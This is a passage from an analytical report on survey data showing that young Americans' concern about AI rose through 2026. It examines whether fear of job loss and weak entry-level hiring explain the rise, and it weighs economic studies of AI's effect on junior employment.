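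The age gap in the US was small in 2025 because young Americans were unusually worried, not because older Americans were relaxed. Older Americans were about 5 points less concerned than older Greeks, while young Americans were almost 30 points more concerned than young Greeks. Americans under 35 were also more concerned than adults of all ages in 20 of the other 24 countries.

This is more surprising because young Americans had heard more about AI than older Americans, and in many countries people who had heard a lot about it were more likely than others to be mainly excited. In South Korea, for example, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Young adults had heard more about AI in nearly every country. In the US, 60% of people under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 38% of those 50 and older.

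The American age pattern in 2026 is unusual compared with the rest of the world in 2025. That comparison may be out of date, because young people's opinions elsewhere could have changed since the 2025 survey, as young Americans' opinions quickly did after 2024.

### Signs of change abroad in 2026

Pew's next international survey covered 37 countries and found growing concern in some places (Lippert et al., *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, September 17, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share who were more concerned than excited was 37%, and Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The median had been 34% a year earlier, but adding new countries could have raised it without anyone changing their mind.

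South Korea offers a better comparison because Pew included it both times. In 2025, excitement was more common than concern there, by 22% to 16%, and Israel was the only other country where this was true. In 2026 Israel was the only one, so excitement must have lost its lead in South Korea. The shift could have been small, and we can't tell from this which age groups changed their views.

Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall, although worry was high in Western countries. The difference from Pew's results may come partly from the choice of countries and partly from the questions asked. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited about having it in daily life.

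The research firm GlobeScan asked members of Gen Z in several countries how serious the dangers of AI are. In the US, 40% answered "very serious", compared with about 13% in China, according to Trellis' *Global AI sentiment gap emerges between Gen Z in U.S. and China*. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) puts several European countries in between, including Germany at 24% and France at 18%. It also lists India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya among the places with high concern, so young Americans are one of several groups near the top. These figures cover only Gen Z, so they don't show whether young people are more worried than their elders, and the differences could reflect how worried each country is as a whole.

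### Young people's fears about jobs elsewhere

Young Americans seem less unusual in their worries about jobs. TechSpot reported that people aged 18 to 34 were the most worried about AI-related job losses in some of the 37 countries Pew surveyed in 2026. The Next Web reported that in a European Commission survey of 18 EU member states that spring, fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated respondents. It concluded that the picture in Europe was the same as in America.

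That conclusion goes too far, because the Commission's finding is about jobs, while Pew's American trend is about AI in daily life generally, and people can answer the two questions very differently. South Koreans were the least concerned of any public in Pew's 2025 survey, with five in six adults not mainly concerned about AI. A year later, 76% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, tying with Australians as the most pessimistic of the 37 publics, ahead of Americans at 71%. In S&P Global (2026), 67% of South Korean internet users agreed that AI could replace their own job. Koreans may have become more worried after the 2025 survey, but their low concern that year suggests that fear for jobs doesn't determine how they feel about AI overall. A single European survey also can't show a shift over time, and Pew had previously asked its jobs question only in the US.

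Surveys also differ on which groups fear AI most. S&P Global surveyed internet users in South Korea, India, China and the US, and found no link between household income and feeling threatened by AI, and little difference by education. In many of the middle-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because others were less sure what would happen.

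People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market than on their own jobs. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 45% to 66% of people, depending on the country, thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about its effect on their current job.

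## Do fears about jobs account for the rise?

Fear that AI will take jobs is the most common explanation for young adults' rising concern, and it probably accounts for part of the rise. Young adults have become much more likely to expect job losses. But people in their thirties and forties also became more likely to expect them, and their concern rose far less.

### Who makes the connection

McClain and Park's headline describes young adults as wary of AI and "concerned it will take jobs", but they don't claim that one caused the other. Axios linked the two more directly, reporting that excitement had dropped as concerns about jobs and society grew. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had blamed young people's fear of AI on schools that don't teach them about it and companies that won't hire them.

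Zach Hrynowski of Gallup told Axios that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be behind the rise in anger among Gen Z, and that young people may feel more threatened than someone in mid-career who "is playing around with AI".

This explanation is somewhat plausible because young people have more of their careers ahead of them. Pew asks about jobs over the next 20 years, which is about half a career for a 25-year-old. Most 60-year-olds will have retired long before that period ends, so they are mainly predicting what will happen to other people.

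### Job expectations and concern by age

People who answered Pew's jobs question in 2024 and 2026 could also say that AI would make little difference or that they were not sure. McClain and Park give the share expecting fewer jobs by age, shown here next to the change in concern over the same two years:

| Age group | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in concern |
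| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and older | 58% | 63% | +5 points | 0 points |

Young adults had the largest increase on both questions, as we would expect if fear for jobs were raising their concern. The margins of error for these changes are about 6 points for adults under 30, 4 for people aged 30 to 49, and 5 for the two older groups. The rise in job pessimism is larger than the margin of error for both groups under 50.

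Among people aged 50 to 64, concern about AI fell by 9 points while job pessimism rose by 3. The rise could be chance, but nothing suggests that pessimism fell enough to explain the drop in concern. In 2026, nearly three-quarters of them expected fewer jobs, about the same share as among young adults, yet they were the least concerned age group.

The comparison with people aged 30 to 49 also fits the jobs explanation poorly. Concern about AI rose 12 points more among young adults than among this older group, but job pessimism rose only 4 points more, which is within the 7.4-point margin of error for that difference.

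Part of the change among young adults was that they caught up with older people's pessimism about jobs. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, grouped by what they thought AI would do to companies, consumers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected it to replace workers' skills and reduce wages and hiring. Another 33.5% thought it would make workers better at their jobs, and younger people were more likely than older people to be in this group. By 2026 young Americans were as pessimistic about jobs as other working-age Americans.

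### How much can a 12-point rise explain?

Suppose that expecting fewer jobs makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to be concerned about AI, and that this effect is the same for everyone and does not change over time. Then:

change in concern = change in share expecting fewer jobs × effect of expecting fewer jobs

For young adults, this gives 0.12 × 30, or 3.6 of the 16 points. The 30 points are only an illustration, but the 2024 results limit how large the actual difference between the two groups could have been. That year, 61% of young adults expected fewer jobs and 39% were concerned. If everyone who was concerned also expected fewer jobs, then 64% of those who expected fewer jobs were concerned (39 ÷ 61), and none of the others were. With a difference of 64 points, the rise in job pessimism would account for 7.7 points.

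At the extreme, growing pessimism about jobs could account for 12 points of the rise, leaving 4 that could be sampling error. This assumes that each one-point increase in job pessimism raises the share who are mainly concerned about AI by a full point. People who had recently become pessimistic about jobs would have to react very strongly for that to happen, yet more than a third of the young adults who already expected job losses in 2024 were not mainly concerned about AI.

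The same calculation can be done for every age group:

| Age group | Actual change in concern | Predicted with a 30-point effect | Predicted with a one-for-one effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +16 points | +3.6 points | +12 points |
| 30–49 | +4 points | +2.4 points | +8 points |
| 50–64 | −9 points | +0.9 points | +3 points |
| 65 and older | 0 points | +1.5 points | +5 points |

A 30-point effect fits people aged 30 to 49 fairly well but leaves most of the rise among young adults unexplained. A one-for-one effect nearly accounts for the young adults' rise but predicts too much concern in every older group. Something else could have reduced older people's concern at the same time, but then job expectations alone would not explain why the age groups diverged.

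A defender of the jobs explanation could reply that the effect of expected job losses on concern about AI has grown. Many young adults already expected job losses in 2024, but they may care more about them now. Someone who thought AI would eventually eliminate some jobs may have since realized that they could lose their own.

Growing concern among young adults who expected fewer jobs could plausibly explain the whole rise. With a 30-point difference in 2024, about 51% of this group were concerned, compared with 21% of other young adults. If the others stayed at 21%, concern among those who expected fewer jobs would have to reach 68% to bring the total to 55% in 2026.

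Pew could check this by comparing people's answers to the questions about concern and job losses in each survey. If concern rose just as much among young adults who did not expect job losses, the rise would need another explanation. If it rose only among those who did, fears about jobs would be a much more likely explanation.

### Fear for one's own job

In a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The polling firm Generation Lab ran the survey between July 29 and August 4, and Axios reported it in *Youth poll* (2026).

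The share of young people who have lost jobs to AI could be far below 27%, even if respondents are all right about the cause. If AI had replaced only about 0.6% of workers, spread at random, and each respondent would hear about a job loss among 50 workers, 27% would know of at least one. A small number of layoffs can therefore frighten many people. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, and Axios noted that research suggests fewer losses than people believe.

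In the same poll, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, or more so. This is compatible with the 8-point rise in concern that Pew found, because up to 29% could have become less comfortable. The question also doesn't measure how comfortable people were to begin with.

In June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that this worry was spread fairly evenly by age. Asking about the whole household may hide some age differences, since a retired person can worry about a spouse's job and a 20-year-old about a parent's. Even so, the responses give no sign that young adults feel unusually at risk.

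The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, surveyed more than 1,500 American workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. Of these, 24% saw AI as a threat to their own career and 42% saw it as a threat to jobs in general. Age made no statistically detectable difference to either answer. However, the analysis compared workers aged 50 and older with younger workers, so it could have missed a pattern specific to workers in their twenties.

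Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, instead asked American workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, although the researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI gave a modestly higher figure than those in less exposed ones, 21% compared with 16%. The researchers didn't ask workers who don't use AI this question until March 2026, so the answers can't show whether fear among workers as a whole had grown.

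These polls show widespread personal fear, but they don't show that it grew faster among young adults than among older people. Gallup's finding that more young workers now think AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits comes closest to showing this, but it doesn't include older workers for comparison.

People also worry about more than jobs. In 2021, 19% of concerned adults gave job loss as their main reason, but they made up only about 7% of all adults. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022), 8% of concerned adults worried that AI would become too powerful, another 8% that people would misuse it, and 7% that people would rely on it too much. In the same survey, 46% of all adults were excited about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work, while 26% were concerned.

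Those answers predate ChatGPT and cover adults of all ages. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that about half of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 largely share these worries. A young person could therefore become more concerned about AI for reasons that have little to do with work.

### Confidence in finding a job

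Young Americans have also lost confidence in the job market, whatever they blame for it. According to the second part of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 62% of young workers told Gallup in October 2021 that it was a good time to find a quality job, but only 20% thought so by late 2025. Their concern about AI rose over much of the same period.

Older workers lost confidence too. Fioroni, in *U.S. Worker Thriving Declines as Job Market Pessimism Grows*, reported that the share of all workers who thought it was a good time to find a quality job fell from 70% in mid-2022 to 28% in late 2025. By then, younger workers had become more pessimistic than older ones, and 41% of those 65 and older still thought it was a good time. College graduates were slightly more confident than other workers until 2024 but 16 points less confident by late 2025, which fits a slowdown in white-collar hiring.

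In another Gallup survey, the World Poll, the age groups diverged after 2023. Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally* reports that the share of Americans aged 15 to 34 who thought it was a good time to find a job where they lived fell from 70% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Over those two years, the share fell by 27 points in this group, 15 points among people aged 35 to 54, and 6 points among those 55 and older.

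This age pattern resembles Pew's trend more closely than the answers about AI and jobs do. Confidence in the job market fell most among young people, whose concern about AI rose, and least among older people, whose concern fell. The international comparison also fits, since in 2025 the US had the largest gap of any country between older and younger people's confidence in the job market, and young Americans were unusually concerned about AI compared with young people elsewhere.

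The timing fits the jobs explanation less well. Young people's confidence fell by 15 points in 2024, but Pew found no increase in their concern about AI that August. Their concern rose in 2025, as their confidence continued to fall. It may take time for people who can't find work to blame AI, or some other development after the summer of 2024 may have made them more concerned.

A poor job market also doesn't always make people wary of AI. In South Korea, only 28% of people aged 15 to 34 thought 2025 was a good time to find a job, well below the American figure, yet the country had the lowest concern about AI in Pew's survey that year. Concern may depend on whether people think AI is making jobs scarce, but the World Poll had no question about that.

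EIG found that workers who thought good jobs were hard to find were more likely to see AI as a threat, both to jobs in general and to their own careers. A difficult job search may make people suspicious of AI, fear of AI may make the job market look worse, or some people may be gloomy about both. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, suspected that AI gets some of the blame for other problems because "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

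According to Gallup, young people's confidence fell most among women, the most educated, and those without full-time work. If the job market explains the rise in their concern about AI, that concern should have risen most in the same groups. Pew's samples of young adults are small for such a test, but combining several surveys would help.

### Experiments on job threats

An experiment could test the explanation more directly by making some people feel that AI threatens jobs, then asking everyone how they feel about AI. Several experiments have used a similar design, but most measured people's political views rather than their feelings about AI.

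*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some respondents, chosen at random, read a statement in which a fictitious politician warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. They were 6.7 points more likely than people who read no statement to want politicians to intervene, and 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view. We can't tell how much of the effect came from the warning rather than the promise.

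A more personal threat can also change people's policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that how likely workers think they are to lose their jobs to automation affects their policy preferences and their intentions at work.

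In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. People who read that AI would replace workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than people who read that it would create jobs, and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. If a belief about jobs can affect trust in democracy, it could plausibly also affect how people feel about AI in daily life.

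However, telling people that AI threatens jobs may not frighten them much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, these forecasts raised worry about job loss only slightly and left policy preferences essentially unchanged. Individually, only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on worry, perhaps because people found it more believable.

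Reassurance had a clearer effect in *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024). Americans and Germans became less concerned after receiving scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on jobs, though the response depended on what they already believed. The results may differ because most people already expect job losses, so they learn little from another warning.

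Reading a single text is also very different from applying for jobs for months, so small effects in an experiment don't rule out large ones in real life. But these studies mostly tested adults of all ages, and job fears can explain the rise only if the threat affected young adults much more than people in their thirties and forties.

Attitudes to AI can also change while fear for one's job stays the same. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had working-age British adults try generative AI. The participants became more positive about the technology and did not feel that their jobs were at greater risk.

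Outside experiments, it is harder to tell which attitude comes first. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the US, UK, Denmark and India, and found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about its political effects. The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status as well as its pay. Young people who want a meaningful career could therefore react strongly to a threat to it, but people who already distrust AI may also be quicker to expect it to harm their industry.

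## Is AI reducing entry-level hiring?

Economists disagree about whether AI is already taking entry-level jobs. Young workers' employment has weakened since 2022 in the occupations where AI can do the most, but several other changes affected those occupations at about the same time, and researchers have had trouble separating their effects from AI's.

### Young workers and graduates in 2026

In April 2026, 7.6% of Americans aged 20 to 24 who had or wanted a job were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026), compared with 4.3% of all workers. The bureau's *Table A-10. Selected unemployment indicators, seasonally adjusted* shows rates of 7.5% and 4.1% for October. A half-point change in one month means little, because the rate for young workers is erratic. It was 8.3% in November 2025, 7.0% in January 2026, 7.1% from June to August and 8.0% in September.

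The wider job market weakened late in the year. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, although overall unemployment fell to 4%.

Young workers nearly always have higher unemployment than older ones, so these rates alone don't point to AI. Figures for recent graduates are more telling, because graduates tend to go into the office jobs that AI can assist with or do. The New York Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Its latest update, reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), covers the third quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter:

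| Quarter | Unemployed | Underemployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% |

Underemployed graduates have jobs that don't usually require a degree, though some of those jobs pay well or lead to better ones. By the autumn, unemployment among recent graduates was at its lowest in more than a year, but still well above the 3.6% of March 2019.

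In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates usually had lower unemployment than workers as a whole (the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2026), but now they have higher unemployment. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it.

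Young graduates still have a lower unemployment rate than people their age without degrees. The rates were about 5.7% and 7.2%, respectively, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. The gap has narrowed, perhaps partly because more young people without degrees have stopped looking for work and so are no longer counted as unemployed. Waldron found in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* that the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points among young graduates.

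### Payroll records from millions of workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which handles payroll for other employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in total. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

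From November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have grown by 10% as well. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19%

Most of the 19% gap came from employers hiring fewer beginners, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

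The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025. News reports still quote figures of 13% and 16% from earlier versions of the study, but those were calculated differently.

Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations. If the cause were simply lower demand for software or accounting services, experienced workers should have lost work too. But the comparison can't rule out other causes that mainly affect beginners. When employers stop hiring for any reason, people looking for a first job are shut out even if existing employees keep theirs.

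The economists also used data on how people use the AI model Claude, which distinguish tasks people hand over to it from tasks they do with its help. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over, and did not fall consistently in those where people mostly use AI as an aid. This is the study's hardest result to explain without AI, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would hurt young workers' employment more in one kind of occupation than the other.

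The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In ADP's records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only about 2 points and could have been due to chance. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients also tend to be larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found similar work at smaller or newer firms. The decline may therefore be real in white-collar industries but much smaller across the whole economy.

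### Firms that adopt AI

Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using online résumés and job ads covering more than 280,000 US firms. The August 2025 version covered 62 million workers and found that junior employment fell by nearly 8%. The May 2026 version covers 65 million workers and finds a drop of about 9%.

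The researchers counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at these firms as at others. It then fell by about 9% at adopting firms relative to the others after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. As in the Stanford study, most of the drop came from reduced hiring. Adopting firms' ads for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do.

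Comparing junior and senior workers at the same firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do are much larger than average. If big firms had decided to employ fewer beginners anyway, the economists could mistake that for an effect of AI. They also can't see whether employees use AI without their employer's involvement, which probably makes their estimate too low.

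Adopting firms account for only about 16% of employment in the data. If they employ a typical share of juniors, a 9% drop in junior jobs at these firms would lower total junior employment by only about 1.4%, even if nobody who missed out found a job elsewhere. That would matter to people applying to those firms but would barely show up in national figures.

Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Dallas Fed, reached a similar conclusion in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They found that employment had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but only among younger workers, and that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. According to Courier Texas, young workers' employment share in AI-exposed occupations fell from about 16.4% in 2022 to 15.5% in 2025, a relative drop of about 5%. This is a correlation, so, as with the Stanford study, it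 is difficult to separate the effect of AI from whatever else affected those occupations.

In a second Dallas Fed analysis, Davis looked at pay. Davis reasoned that if AI were simply automating jobs, wages and employment should both fall, but found that experience had become more valuable in occupations exposed to AI, Dallas Express reported. AI may replace knowledge that people can learn from a textbook while making practical experience more useful, which would help established workers and hurt beginners.

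The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* gives the largest estimate, attributing nearly half of a rise in young workers' unemployment to "AI job demand." Yet the share of young people with jobs also rose, because more of them were in the labor force.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Unemployment among recent college graduates should be rising if AI is keeping them out of work, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in summer 2026. The paper used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June to August 2026 with those in the previous four summers. It compared summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher then than in the rest of the year. Unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with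 older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but weaker evidence against a gradual effect, because AI may already have reduced hiring in some of the earlier summers. Also, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Young people could therefore be moving from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, as the payroll records suggest, without unemployment changing much.

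Evidence from firms that spend heavily on AI contradicts the Harvard results. The payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026. The firms that invested most in AI increased their number of entry-level workers by 12% in the two years after adopting it (Gaines 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, takes this as a sign that AI isn't replacing entry-level workers.

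But fast-growing firms tend to buy more software and hire more people. The 12% figure doesn't show whether they would have hired even more beginners without AI. The two studies also define adoption differently. One counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for AI subscriptions, and the other if it advertises for staff to rebuild its work around AI.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the recent pattern is new. Using government records, they found that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries, from a 2021–22 base to the end of 2025. Using the same method, they found relative declines of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before generative AI.

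Beginners' employment in these industries therefore falls in bad times even without AI. In the earlier recessions, older workers' employment in exposed industries fell too, but this time it has held up. In the household survey, the recent relative decline for young workers was about 12% by one method and 2% by another, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs, but that the data can't show whether AI is the reason.

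### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and cutting back on new hires is easier than dismissing staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The relative decline for young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI stayed at about 18 points. AI-exposed jobs are generally less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office jobs.

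Hosseini and Lichtinger used unexpected interest-rate changes to check whether junior workers at firms adopting AI were especially vulnerable to such changes, and found no sign that they were. Meng and Chen's test was too imprecise to rule out interest rates as an explanation. Rates remain a plausible cause of slow hiring in general. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak November figures to high rates and inflation.

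Another possibility is that employers hired too many people during the pandemic recovery and have been correcting for it. The Stanford economists can partly check this with a set of firms they followed from 2018. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below where it was before the pandemic. If employers were only correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped around the end of 2022. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference to the results.

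Employers can overcorrect, though, and some may be cautious about hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Axios reported that many chief executives thought they had overhired during the pandemic and did not want to hire people they might soon have to lay off. They had stopped filling some junior positions because they assumed AI would eventually do the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger also suspect that employers were acting on expectations, because the drop they found began in early 2023, sooner than automation usually affects employment. If employers have overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

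### Remote work

A beginner learns a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues. Training is harder when a team works from home, and a firm that can recruit nationwide may prefer someone who already knows the job.

Researchers at the New York Fed found that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among college graduates under 29, The Daily Upside reported. These graduates' unemployment rate averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point increase. Harvard economist David Deming also favors this explanation. He told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that something else started the decline.

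Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so it is hard to separate the effects of remote work and AI. When the Stanford economists adjusted for how many job ads in each occupation offered remote work, the decline for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They also found that, among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, young workers still did worse in the more exposed ones.

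The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job ads. Fairlie and Wu found no clear AI effect in the summer of 2026, but they did find some evidence that graduates' unemployment was linked to remote work.

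### More graduates and fewer openings

Quartz attributes the problem to too many graduates competing for too few jobs that require degrees. This could explain why over 40% of recent graduates are underemployed, but it explains the payroll results less well. A larger supply of graduates should let firms fill graduate jobs more easily and perhaps pay less. Instead, young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs fell while their base pay changed little compared with other jobs. That looks more like a fall in demand for young workers, although pay often takes time to adjust.

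The Stanford study's biggest weakness is still that its estimates depend heavily on whether they are adjusted for education. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6, a decline small enough that it could be chance. If graduate jobs are doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education, the smaller numbers are closer to the truth. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. The data don't show which explanation is right.

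Competition for jobs can also increase because fewer are open. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, attributes young graduates' difficulties to slow hiring across the whole economy. It notes that hiring is weak in all kinds of industries, and that the information sector, which many people consider highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains most of graduates' difficulties, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, because AI-exposed occupations such as accounting and customer service exist in almost every industry.

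AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations exposed to it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and AI is unlikely to be the main reason young people in general struggle to find work.

### Hiring slowed before concern rose

The slowdown in junior hiring began in 2022 or early 2023, depending on the study. By November 2024, unemployment among recent graduates was 5.3%, the highest in about three years, according to Marketplace's *For college grads, the labor market grows a bit weaker* (2024). Yet only 39% of young adults were concerned about AI in August 2024, and most of the later rise in concern came after hiring had been weak for two years.

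Here is their concern next to the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Year | Concern, ages 18–29 | Unemployment, ages 16–24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 9.7% |
| 2022 | 29% | 8.1% |
| 2023 | 42% | 7.9% |
| 2024 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 47% | no annual average |
| 2026 | 55% | 9.2% (June) |

The unemployment rates are annual averages, except for the June 2026 rate, which comes from the bureau's monthly series. The bureau did not collect data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown.

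Concern jumped in 2023, when youth unemployment was at its lowest in the table, so a lack of jobs can't explain that jump. It is a more plausible explanation for the rise after 2024, because unemployment was higher by then. But the job market did not steadily worsen as concern grew. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 8.3% in November 2025 to 7.1% in June 2026, when Pew found concern at 55%. Axios also cited a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter in which 77% of recent graduates had found work within three months, up from 63% a year earlier.

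In the payroll data, the gap specific to AI-exposed jobs grew from 15% to 19% over that year. Young adults' concern also grew, but most of them would not have known this figure, which covers only people aged 22 to 25.

Concern could also lag behind hiring, because many people who were in college when hiring slowed had not yet applied for a full-time job. They would have learned how hard it was to find one when they or their friends graduated.

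### Why uncertain evidence can still be frightening

Young people have good reason to worry about AI even without proof that it has already taken jobs. A student choosing a major has to guess what employers will want in four years. Even a one-in-four chance that AI will eliminate most entry-level jobs in a field is a serious risk to someone about to spend years preparing for that field. A bad start can also reduce lifetime income, which depends strongly on early-career earnings.

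The economists Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about how AI is affecting the job market today, but according to Gaines all three signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that it could displace workers on a large scale. Humlum thinks students who feel that AI has already harmed their prospects are drawing "a very premature conclusion." Even if he is right about the present, they could still have good reason to worry about the next 20 years, the period Pew asks about.

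A weak job market could raise concern about AI even if AI had no part in causing it. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate whom Gaines interviewed, had sent about 450 applications and gotten 19 interviews but no offers. Applicants in that position rarely find out why they were rejected, and AI is a plausible explanation they often hear. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

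People who blame weak entry-level hiring on interest rates or remote work may still become more worried about AI, because losing a job to AI is worse when a new one takes a year to find. And if firms are leaving junior positions empty because they expect AI to fill them, graduates who blame AI are partly right, even though AI is not yet doing the work they applied for.

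## Does using AI ease or increase young adults' concern?

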